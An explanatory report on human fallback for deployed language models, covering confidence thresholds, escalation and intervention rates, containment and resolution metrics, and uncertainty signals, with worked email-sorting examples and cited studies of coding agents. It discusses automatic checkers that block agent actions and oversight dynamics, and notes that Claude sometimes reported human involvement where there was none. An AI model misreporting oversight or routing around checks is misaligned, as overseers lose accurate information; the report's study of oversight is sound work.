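# Human fallback for deployed language models: how often people must step in, what it prevents and what it costs

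## What a human fallback is and the numbers that describe it

A human fallback is an arrangement in which a deployed language model (a program that reads and writes text) handles most items alone and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Organisations use one when a model is good enough to save labour but too unreliable to trust with every item, for example in sorting mail, coding survey answers or extracting facts from medical records. The design assumes that a number computed for each item can separate the outputs likely to be wrong from the rest. How well this works depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, though each is simple to define.

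### One case, from arrival to log

In a system that uses a model to sort a company's incoming email, for example, each message is a case, or unit of work. The model reads the message and produces a label, such as "refund request". The system then computes a confidence signal, a number meant to be higher when the label is more likely to be right. This number might come from the model's internal probabilities or from a certainty rating in its output. If it is at or above a threshold, the system accepts the case, and the label takes effect without anyone checking it. If it is below the threshold, the system escalates the case to a reviewer, who confirms the label, corrects it or takes over the message. Finally, the system logs the label, the confidence, the route and any reviewer decision.

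The log records a human verdict only for the escalated messages, so nobody knows how many accepted labels were wrong until someone checks a random sample of them.

A system also needs a built-in way to hand cases to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume automated systems will pass on unusual cases on their own. Without a mechanism for escalating, a system may register high uncertainty and carry on anyway. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim that should be escalated because the income records contradict the declared income. In Microsoft's published design pattern for this step, the system falls back to a simpler program or to a human once it reaches a set threshold. The pitfalls Microsoft lists are mostly on the human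 side: the hand-off comes too late, the signal is easy to miss, or the person does not know what to do after taking over.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two sources of doubt, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available information does not settle the answer or the model has learned the relationship between inputs and answers badly. It is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. For example, an email that is half complaint and half refund request is ambiguous, while one about a product launched yesterday is novel. A classifier that only compares the known labels with each other can detect ambiguity but miss novelty entirely.

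### Approving, watching and labelling

People often call this arrangement "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad to be useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses it for giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. Someone who labels training examples influences a future version of the model but doesn't change how today's messages are handled. A reviewer's corrections may also become training data later, but that is a second use of the same work.

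*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to classify people who act while the system is running: would an output take effect if the person did nothing? If not, the person is a gate, like a clerk who must approve every label. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become. If the output would take effect anyway and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch, like a supervisor who watches a dashboard and can step in.

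A fallback as a whole fits neither definition, because accepted cases go through without human action and escalated cases stop until someone acts. Baum and Laux allow for this, since their classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. For example, a car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but not to choose a route. On that reading, a fallback is a gate only on the cases that the threshold marks for escalation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, lists escalation as a form of oversight separate from reviewing each output, monitoring overall behaviour and holding the authority to override. It requires an escalation pathway to have specified triggers, named people and response times.

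*LAAF* also relays repeated warnings that approving everything, which looks like the safest of these arrangements, becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. With experience, users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, tend to move from approving each action (a gate) to interrupting when needed (a switch). According to Anthropic's data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise over the same span from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. In a fallback, the confidence signal determines where to look, instead of the user.

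### Four rates and the formula that joins them

Coverage, written c, is the share of cases the system accepts without review. The accepted error rate, r, is the share of those accepted cases that are wrong. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines counterparts to both: coverage is the average of a selection function (1 for accept, 0 for reject), and risk is the average loss on accepted cases only. The reviewer success rate, h, is the share of escalated cases that end up right after review. The system error rate is the share of all cases, accepted or escalated, that end up wrong.

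The last follows from the other three. Of N cases, the system accepts c × N, and a share r of these are wrong, which makes c × r × N errors. It escalates the remaining (1 − c) × N, and a share 1 − h of these are still wrong after review. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

**System error rate = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − h)**

In a running example with invented figures, the email model sorts 10,000 messages a month, and its confidence falls into four bands.

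| Confidence | Cases | Model right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 5,000 | 98% | 100 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 1,500 | 78% | 330 |
| Below 0.70 | 1,500 | 50% | 750 |
| All | 10,000 | 86.2% | 1,380 |

A reviewer is right 95% of the time, whichever band the message comes from. A review costs $4 and an uncorrected error costs $40. Without any fallback, the 1,380 errors cost $55,200 a month.

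Suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.85. The system accepts 7,000 messages, of which 300 are wrong, so c is 0.70 and r is 300 ÷ 7,000, or about 4.3%. The other 3,000 go to the reviewer, who leaves 5% of them, or 150, wrong. So 450 of the 10,000 messages end up wrong, a system error rate of 4.5%. The formula gives the same rate, since 0.70 × 0.0429 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.030 + 0.015 = 0.045.

The 300 accepted errors are 4.3% of accepted messages and 3% of all messages, so an error rate is ambiguous unless its base is given. The reviewer success rate is the share of escalated messages that end up with the right label, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. The model had already labelled 1,920 of the 3,000 escalated messages correctly, so a reviewer who approved every label unchanged would score 64% without correcting any errors.

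Many formal treatments leave out the second half of the formula. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the system answers "no" below a lower cut-off and "yes" above an upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. It looks for the cut-offs that give the most correct decisions within a fixed limit on the number of reviews, but it assumes a perfect reviewer. With h at 100%, the email system's error rate at a threshold of 0.85 would be 3% instead of 4.5%, and additional reviews could never add errors. With h at 95%, they can. If the reviewer handled all 10,000 messages, 500 would end up wrong, compared with 450 at a threshold of 0.85 and 350 at 0.95, because the model is right more often than the reviewer in the top band.

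In one medical task, coverage depended heavily on the signal used to choose cases for review, as well as on the model. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to judge for 136 patients whether each change of treatment began a new line of therapy, and compared ways of choosing which patients a clinician should review. The remaining error fell to 5% after review of 44.6% of the patients with the researchers' own selection score, 62.2% when review started with the patients on whom the model reported least confidence, and 81.9% when patients were picked at random. With the same model, coverage at that error level was therefore about 55%, 38% or 18%.

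The random arm also suggests how the study counted errors. Under random review, about 70% of the unreviewed patients were classified correctly. A 30% error rate among the 18% of the cohort left unreviewed is roughly 5% of the whole cohort. This fits a system error rate that counts every reviewed patient as correct, so any mistakes by the clinicians would add to that rate.

### From rejecting a case to deferring to a person

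The idea behind human fallback is half a century older than language models. C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and Hellman and Raviv restated it the same year in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The rule is to compute the probability of each possible class given the observation, take the largest, and reject the case if it falls below a threshold t. The choice of t depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Raising t reduces errors but increases rejections, and no other rule rejects fewer cases for a given error rate.

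That guarantee assumes that the probabilities are true. When a system estimates them with error, as every language model does, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed this, proposed a separate threshold for each class, and tested the idea on remote-sensing images. The email sorter, for example, might need a higher probability to accept "legal notice" than to accept "newsletter".

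El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for this line of work and studied which trade-offs between coverage and error are achievable. They showed that on some data a linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every case, even when an error-free classifier exists.

These methods give every rejected case the same fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) objects that someone still has to decide the case, and that person also makes mistakes. It proposes "learning to defer", in which the model either predicts or says PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker answers, possibly with information the model lacks. During training, the penalty for a PASS depends on the decision-maker's error on that case, instead of being constant. The paper proves that the older method is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss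 is the same on every example, as it would be for someone who never errs.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a non-pigmented form of the disease. Under Chow's logic, those patients would go to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The email example leaves out this problem because it assumes the reviewer is right on 95% of messages at every confidence level. If the reviewer were right on only 80% of the messages below 0.70, because people also find those messages hard, the reviewer would get 375 messages wrong instead of 150 at a threshold of 0.85. The system error rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.75% with the same model.

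In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) defined the combined system's loss as the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases it defers. The system error formula expresses the same sum in rates. They also showed that, when only errors count, the best possible rule is to defer exactly when the model's probability of being right is no higher than the expert's. If reviews are free, applying this rule to the email bands leaves messages at 0.95 and above with the model and sends the rest to the reviewer.

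Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A simple model trained alone on two groups of cases may fit neither well, whereas one trained with the deferral rule could specialise in the group the expert handles badly. Joint training is harder for an organisation that rents a language model from its developer, because it often cannot retrain the model and controls little beyond the signal, the threshold and the choice of reviewer.

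*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends that last choice. Its system picks both the expert who will take a case and the extra information to obtain for that expert, each of which carries a fee. It must choose before seeing the information. An expert who does worse unaided can be the best choice if the information improves that expert's answers enough to cover its fee and close the gap to the other experts.

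## Deciding what counts as an intervention and counting it

At a threshold of 0.85, the email system escalates 3,000 of its 10,000 messages, so its intervention rate is 30%. This rate is easy to calculate because the system has one unit, the message, and one way for a person to get involved. Most deployed systems have several of each. A coding agent may take a hundred actions on one task, a customer may ask for a person before the model has answered, and an employee may fix an output a week later without telling anyone. Calculating an intervention rate for such a system requires first deciding what to count, whose decision to step in matters, and how to treat cases missing from the log.

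### Actions, turns, sessions and people

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely, and 720 crossed its boundary. Under the older manual setting, all 720, or 7.2% of actions, would have waited for the user's approval. Under the newer setting, a second model reviewed them, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and the other 3 went to the user. A person therefore had to step in on 0.03% of all actions, which is 0.4% of reviewed actions and 43% of denied actions.

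A rate per action or per turn is also a poor measure of how often people have to stop what they are doing. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. If each turn independently has a 5% chance of being interrupted, a session of ten turns has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one interruption. Real interruptions probably cluster in sessions that go badly, which would lower the 40%, but the share of sessions with an interruption would usually still be well above 5%.

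Figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a built-in agent, are easy to misread for this reason. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that checks some of the agent's actions before they run. The model blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use Auto-review. For comparison, they say some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

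The 40% and the 7% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats. If each chat had 50 actions and each interrupted chat had one interruption, interrupting 7% of chats would mean interrupting 0.14% of actions. A filter that blocked 40% of actions would block something in practically every chat of that length. The real improvement could therefore be much larger than the two numbers suggest. It could also be smaller, because the 7% covers everyone using the mode, while the 40% covers only some companies, which may have had unusually strict rules. A block also doesn't always involve a person, because the checker sends its reasons back to the agent, which can often find another route. A fair comparison would need the share of chats interrupted at the same companies before and after, which Gomes and McPeak do not give.

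About 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a denial by a similar automatic checker since mid-May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure counts denials, after which Claude often finds a safer way to proceed without asking anyone, so it is not directly comparable with Cursor's 7% of chats.

Surveys add another unit, the share of people who say they intervene. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That share is compatible with almost any rate of intervention per task.

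### Who starts it, and what the log leaves out

A person may get involved because the model handed over the case, a fixed rule required it, a reviewer noticed something or a customer insisted. Microsoft sorts its customer-service agents' escalations in roughly this way, as "system intended", "system unintended" or "user requested". An intended escalation follows from a business rule set by the agent's builder, and Microsoft treats it as an expected outcome that needs no investigation.

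When people supervise by watching, the definition must specify which of their reactions count. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*. GitHub's Copilot agent had opened these after developers assigned it an issue. The researchers counted an intervention only when a developer tagged the agent in a comment, since Copilot ignores all other comments. By this definition, 58% of the pull requests had no intervention. Developers merged 2,729 of these, but in 38% of the merged ones, the developer had also committed changes personally instead of asking the agent to make them.

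Adding these roughly 1,040 silent cases to the 3,205 with a tagged comment raises the intervention rate from 42% to 56%. Developers merged about 1,690 pull requests, or 22% of the total, without giving the agent feedback or adding their own work.

Even 56% is a rough figure. Some of the extra commits don't correct a mistake by the agent; one developer used them partly to resolve a conflict with other people's changes. The count also misses failures that nobody commented on. In one case Copilot edited 14 files, and the developer closed the pull request without commenting, then solved the problem in a separate one that changed 2 files. Another developer assigned the same issue to Copilot three times, and Copilot opened a new pull request each time, so counting by issue would give a different rate.

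*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then objected by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting that the result was broken. The intervention rate is therefore 4.5% if only interruptions count and 50.2% if later objections count too. The higher figure is less certain because it relies on a language model to identify objections.

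Sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything are mostly missing from these data, because the logging tool publishes a session along with the code that the developer commits. Baumann and colleagues' success ratings average 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that the average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had gone unrecorded for this reason and were scored zero.

### Containment, resolution and transfer

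In customer service, the containment rate is the share of contacts that never reach a human agent, and the transfer rate, which many vendors call the escalation rate, is the share that do. The resolution rate is the share in which the system solved the customer's problem or the vendor assumes it did.

The problem with containment rates predates language models. *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), a paper by the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG) on the service's automated phone line, reported a containment rate of 62% in fiscal year 2018 and 78% in the first eight months of 2021. But callers who hung up with their problem unsolved counted as contained, so USPS OIG concluded that the rate was overstated and recommended reporting completed and abandoned calls separately.

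Suppose the company in the email example also runs a chat assistant, and that one month's log, again invented, looks like this:

| How the conversation went | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Customer confirmed that the answer helped | 280 |
| Customer got an answer and stopped replying | 270 |
| Customer left before getting an answer | 150 |
| Fixed rule sent it to a person before any answer | 90 |
| Assistant escalated because its confidence was too low | 100 |
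| Customer got an answer, then asked for a person | 110 |
| All | 1,000 |

The transfer rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, so the containment rate is 70%. The resolution rate is 55% if silence after an answer counts as success, and 28% if only a confirmation counts. The company could therefore use the same log to report that the assistant handles 70%, 55% or 28% of conversations by itself.

The confidence threshold caused 100 of the 300 transfers. Lowering it to save staff time would directly affect only those 100, and some of those customers would then get a poor answer and ask for a person anyway.

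Excluding the 240 conversations in which the assistant never gave or attempted an answer raises the resolution rate again, to 550 out of 760, or 72%. Intercom adopted a rule of this kind in mid-2026 for Fin, its customer-service agent. In Intercom's example, a business has 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750 of them, gets the chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The new rule raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500). The "automation rate", the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, stays at 25%. The new resolution rate is a better measure of how well Fin answers when it gets the chance. It is also easier to inflate, because a business can raise it by adding rules that send hard topics straight to staff, even though Fin resolves no more conversations and the automation rate doesn't rise.

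Vendors also treat silence differently. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building such agents, a resolution can be "confirmed" by the customer or "implied". A session counts as resolved if the customer ignores the closing survey, but as abandoned after 60 minutes if the customer stops responding earlier. Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model check that the bot's response was relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* then announced a split between "contained" and "verified" resolutions. Putri (2026), in *Zendesk AI agent resolution rate*, dates the change to 18 May and points out that the headline rate now includes both kinds, so a higher rate after that date may not reflect any improvement.

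Two Microsoft dashboards can show different escalation rates for the same conversation. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* explains that Copilot Studio may split a conversation into several sessions, one for each question, whereas Omnichannel treats it as one. If a customer asks three questions and needs a person only for the last, the escalation rate is 33% in Copilot Studio and 100% in Omnichannel. Oracle's *Live Agent Insights for Skills* keeps separate totals for users transferred and unique users transferred, because the same customer may come back.

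The resolution rate is also too high if it includes customers who come back with the same problem. Microsoft defines first-contact resolution as the share of cases that need no return contact within seven days. If 80 of the 550 customers in the invented log returned within a week with the same problem, the resolution rate would fall from 55% to 47%. The company can subtract these customers only if it recognises them, and one who phones the next day looks like a new contact unless someone links the two records. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user on Intercom's forum noted that Intercom deducts a resolution when the customer reopens the same conversation, and asked whether anyone tracks those who return another way.

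### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The earlier figures on how supervision changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, while full auto-approval rose from 20% to over 40% of sessions, so the two cannot be added up into a single measure of involvement.

The rise in interruptions also does not mean that experienced users are more involved overall. A new user who approves thirty actions one by one and never presses stop has an interruption rate of zero. Anthropic attributes both trends to a shift from approving actions to watching them. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the product required manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. The data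 also cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been different from the start.

An interruption rate is a poor measure of the error rate because people interrupt for many reasons other than a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

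Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these trends suggest that the agent improved. But Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. The average also covers sessions of every difficulty, so a shift towards easier or shorter sessions could explain part of the fall.

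The study also counted how often Claude Code paused to ask for clarification. Across 500,000 sessions, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the volunteers' sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The results may differ because the users were different or because the studies defined clarification differently. Baumann and colleagues give a call to a special question tool as their example of a clarification, and a count of such calls would miss questions the model asks in ordinary text at the end of a turn.

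For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these judgements too, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it. Because the percentages are shares of calls, an agent that makes 200 calls on a task counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single call.

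More recent figures from the same product show that approval rates depend heavily on what users are asked to approve. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% may mean that most prompts concern harmless commands or that many users click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show which. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans began in a mode where an automatic checker replaces most prompts. A comparison of manual approvals before and after that date will therefore show a sharp drop unrelated to the model or users' trust in it.

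### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

The email system's intervention rate could fall from 30% to 20% in at least three ways, with very different results for the messages that nobody checks.

| What changed | Messages | Unchecked | Intervention rate | Errors among unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting month) | 10,000 | 7,000 | 30% | 300 (4.3%) |
| Better model: 1,000 more messages clear the threshold, 98% of them right | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 320 (4.0%) |
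| Easier cases: 5,000 extra messages arrive, all in the top confidence band | 15,000 | 12,000 | 20% | 400 (3.3%) |
| Less attention: reviewers release 1,000 escalated messages unopened | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 660 (8.3%) |

The last row assumes that the released messages are typical of the escalated ones, 64% of which the model had labelled correctly. In that row, the error rate among unchecked messages nearly doubles, although the intervention rate is the same as in the other two scenarios. The error rate is lowest when the cases are easier, even though the model is no better than before.

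Real data show signs of each problem. Sohail and colleagues found that Copilot's documentation changes and bug fixes drew fewer interventions than the overall rate would predict, and new features drew more. A team that assigned the agent more documentation would therefore see its intervention rate fall even if the agent stayed the same. Developers also merged 78% of the pull requests they intervened in, compared with 62% of the rest, perhaps because they gave feedback mainly on work they thought worth saving. If so, fewer interventions could mean that developers discarded more work without trying to fix it.

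Attention is harder to measure. Users in Baumann and colleagues' data kept 65.0% of the lines the agent produced when it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code that the agent wrote almost entirely by itself, which suggests less scrutiny. But these users objected about as often as the others, so they weren't accepting everything.

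To tell the explanations apart, the company needs to log not only the number of escalations but also each message's type and confidence, the model version and the threshold in force. It can then compare similar messages. The 5,000 easy messages would appear as a change in the mix, with accuracy inside each confidence band unchanged. Running a fixed set of old messages through the new model checks more directly whether the model has improved. For every escalation, the log should record who or what started it, whether the reviewer opened the message, how long they spent and whether they changed the label.

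Each message also needs an identifier that links it to the customer and to later events, so that a complaint, a reopened case or a correction made elsewhere counts against the original decision. The same log should record changes to default settings and metric definitions, with their dates. The random audit sample of accepted messages described earlier should also include messages that the system escalated and a reviewer released without reading.

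## Scoring how doubtful each answer is

In the email example, every message arrives with a confidence score, and a threshold determines which messages go to a person. An organisation building such a system must first choose how to produce the score. It can use the model's own probabilities, prompt the model to rate its confidence, compare several answers, train a separate classifier or write fixed rules. Some models also determine when to refer a case to a person. These signals differ in cost, in the access they need and in how they fail.

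### Calibration and ranking quality

A signal is calibrated if its numbers match reality, so that 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are right. It has good ranking quality if wrong outputs score lower than right ones, whatever the numbers are. Four emails are enough to show the difference:

| Email | Model's label | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| B | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.60 |
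| C | Right | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| D | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.20 |

The original scores average 0.96, but only half the labels are right, so the signal is badly overconfident. Multiplying each score by 10 and subtracting 9.1 lowers the average to 0.50, which matches the share of right labels. With four cases, we can check only the average. But rescaling can't change the order of the scores. B still scores above C, so any threshold that accepts C also accepts B.

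The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The four emails form four right-wrong pairs, and the right label scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75 before and after rescaling. A signal that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks no better than chance has 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. The four confidence bands of the 10,000-message example give an AUROC of 0.84 if messages in the same band count as tied.

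Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a signal can also be calibrated but useless. The email model is right on 86.2% of messages, so giving every message a score of 0.862 would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold could only accept all the messages or escalate all of them.

A company that picks its threshold by trying out values on labelled cases mainly needs scores that rank answers well. If it wants to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, it also needs the scores to be calibrated. The AUROC is a limited guide to a fallback because it averages over all possible thresholds, while the system uses only one. A signal with a good AUROC can still give its highest scores to a few wrong answers, and nobody will check them.

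| Signal | Access needed | Extra computing per case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output tokens | Token probabilities | None | Likely wording scores high even when wrong |
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few tokens or one more call | Nearly every case gets the same high number |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text output | One full run per sample | The model repeats the same mistake |
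| Agreement among different models | Several models | One run per added model | The models share a mistake |
| Classifier on internal activity | Model weights and labelled cases | Almost none | Poor scores on unfamiliar kinds of case |
| Fixed rules | Data about the case | None | Problems that nobody foresaw |

### Probability of the output tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest score for an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "refund" has a probability of 0.9 and "request" then has 0.8, the label "refund request" scores 0.72. This method penalises long answers, so ten tokens at 0.9 each score only 0.35. Many systems therefore use the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product for an answer of k tokens. It gives 0.85 for the label and 0.90 for the ten-token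 answer. Other versions measure the gap between the two most likely options, or how widely the probability is spread over the top few tokens.

This signal takes almost no extra computation where the provider discloses the probabilities, because the model computes them anyway. It can also work very well for short answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. A score based on the first token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several samples, which takes several times as much computation, and 0.700 for stated confidence.

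A token probability measures how likely the wording is, so a false answer can score high if its wording is likely. A right answer can also score low because there are several ways to phrase it. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same but compete for probability. Using a fixed list of labels, as in the email system, avoids most of the second problem but not the first.

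### Confidence stated in words

A system can also ask the model to include a number with its answer, such as its certainty from 0 to 100. This works with any model that returns text. A related method shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This method needs access to token probabilities and must account for variants of each word. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several variants, including versions in capitals or with a leading space.

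When models state their confidence as a number, they tend to choose one near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, gave its maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. A score computed from token probabilities in a single pass reached 0.701 on the same test, so those probabilities contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not.

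*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recovers some of that information from the probabilities of the digits. The system supplies the opening "0." and takes the model's probability for each possible next digit. It then averages the midpoints of the ten intervals, weighted by these probabilities. If the model puts 60% on 9, 30% on 8 and 10% on 5, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. Two messages for which the model would write the same digit can therefore get different scores.

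*Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025) used stated confidence in literature screening, where a model reads titles and abstracts to decide which studies belong in a review. It used 2,000 citations that people had already screened for a review on measles. GPT-4o's stated confidence correlated with being right at only 0.17 to 0.42, depending on the screening question. The system therefore also used a "critical agent", a second model call in which the first answer is removed from the options and "None of the above" is added. If the model then picks any other option, the two answers conflict.

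With a confidence threshold of 0.9 and this second check, the system sent about 20% of citations to people, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 94.6%. Hu and colleagues assumed that reviewers are always right. If reviewers were right 95% of the time, as in the email example, accuracy would be about one point lower.

For one screening question, the wording that made the model more accurate on its own led to lower accuracy after human review. When the prompt asked whether measles was the study's main focus, the model alone was 88.1% accurate, and review raised this to 91.1%. When it asked whether the study reported on measles, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 94.6%. These figures imply that the model had misclassified about 22% of the citations people reviewed under the first wording and about 54% under the second, so the first wording's errors, though fewer, were harder to find. A company that chooses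 its prompt by the model's accuracy alone may therefore end up with a worse system.

A program can also estimate a model's confidence from the hedging in its output, without asking the model anything. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, counted 35 terms such as "might" and "possible" in an agent's output and subtracted their share of the words from one. This score predicted errors fairly well when applied to the agent's written reasoning (AUROC 0.792). A count of medical concepts in the same text had an AUROC of 0.426, so answers were not more likely to be right when the reasoning used more technical terms.

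### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If seven of ten runs label an email "refund request", the agreement score is 0.7. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so scoring them takes another step. Zhang and colleagues used a small model to turn each diagnosis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity of every pair of runs.

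One diagnostic agent runs on a hospital's own computers. It questions a simulated patient, requests test results and names a diagnosis. Researchers ran it five times on each of 551 cases drawn from hospital records, covering seven diseases. Agreement among the five runs had an AUROC of 0.860 at separating right from wrong diagnoses, compared with 0.747 for token probability. At a threshold of 0.90, agreement accepted 272 cases (49.4%), of which 98.9% were right. Token probability at a threshold of 0.98 accepted only 22.5% of cases, of which 97.6% were right, so each method accepted about three wrong diagnoses.

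Three errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.2%. The signal also escalated many cases needlessly, as the agent had correctly diagnosed 230 of the 279 cases sent to a clinician. On a harder set of published case reports, with a different model, the best result was 89.9% accuracy on the 32.0% of cases accepted, so about one accepted diagnosis in ten was wrong.

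Zhang and colleagues also withheld the patient's history, so the simulated patient had to invent one. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but token probability hardly changed, and for pneumonia it rose. Both signals still ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before, so token probability had mainly lost its calibration. A token-probability threshold chosen on normal cases would have accepted nearly as many diagnoses, but more of them would have been wrong.

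Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. At the same threshold, seven errors passed with three runs and one passed with ten, while coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.3%. Changing the small model that compares the diagnoses also changed how many cases passed, so a threshold from one set-up can't be copied to another.

Sampling can stop early when the answers clearly agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated this on existing data and needed 19.8 samples per question on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

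The main danger is a model that makes the same mistake every time. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate course had drawn, mostly on hard four-option science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only these high-agreement answers raised accuracy by just four points, from 48% on all entries to 52%. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

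A smaller test of Anthropic's models, with only 48 questions, showed a similar pattern. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few of the questions.

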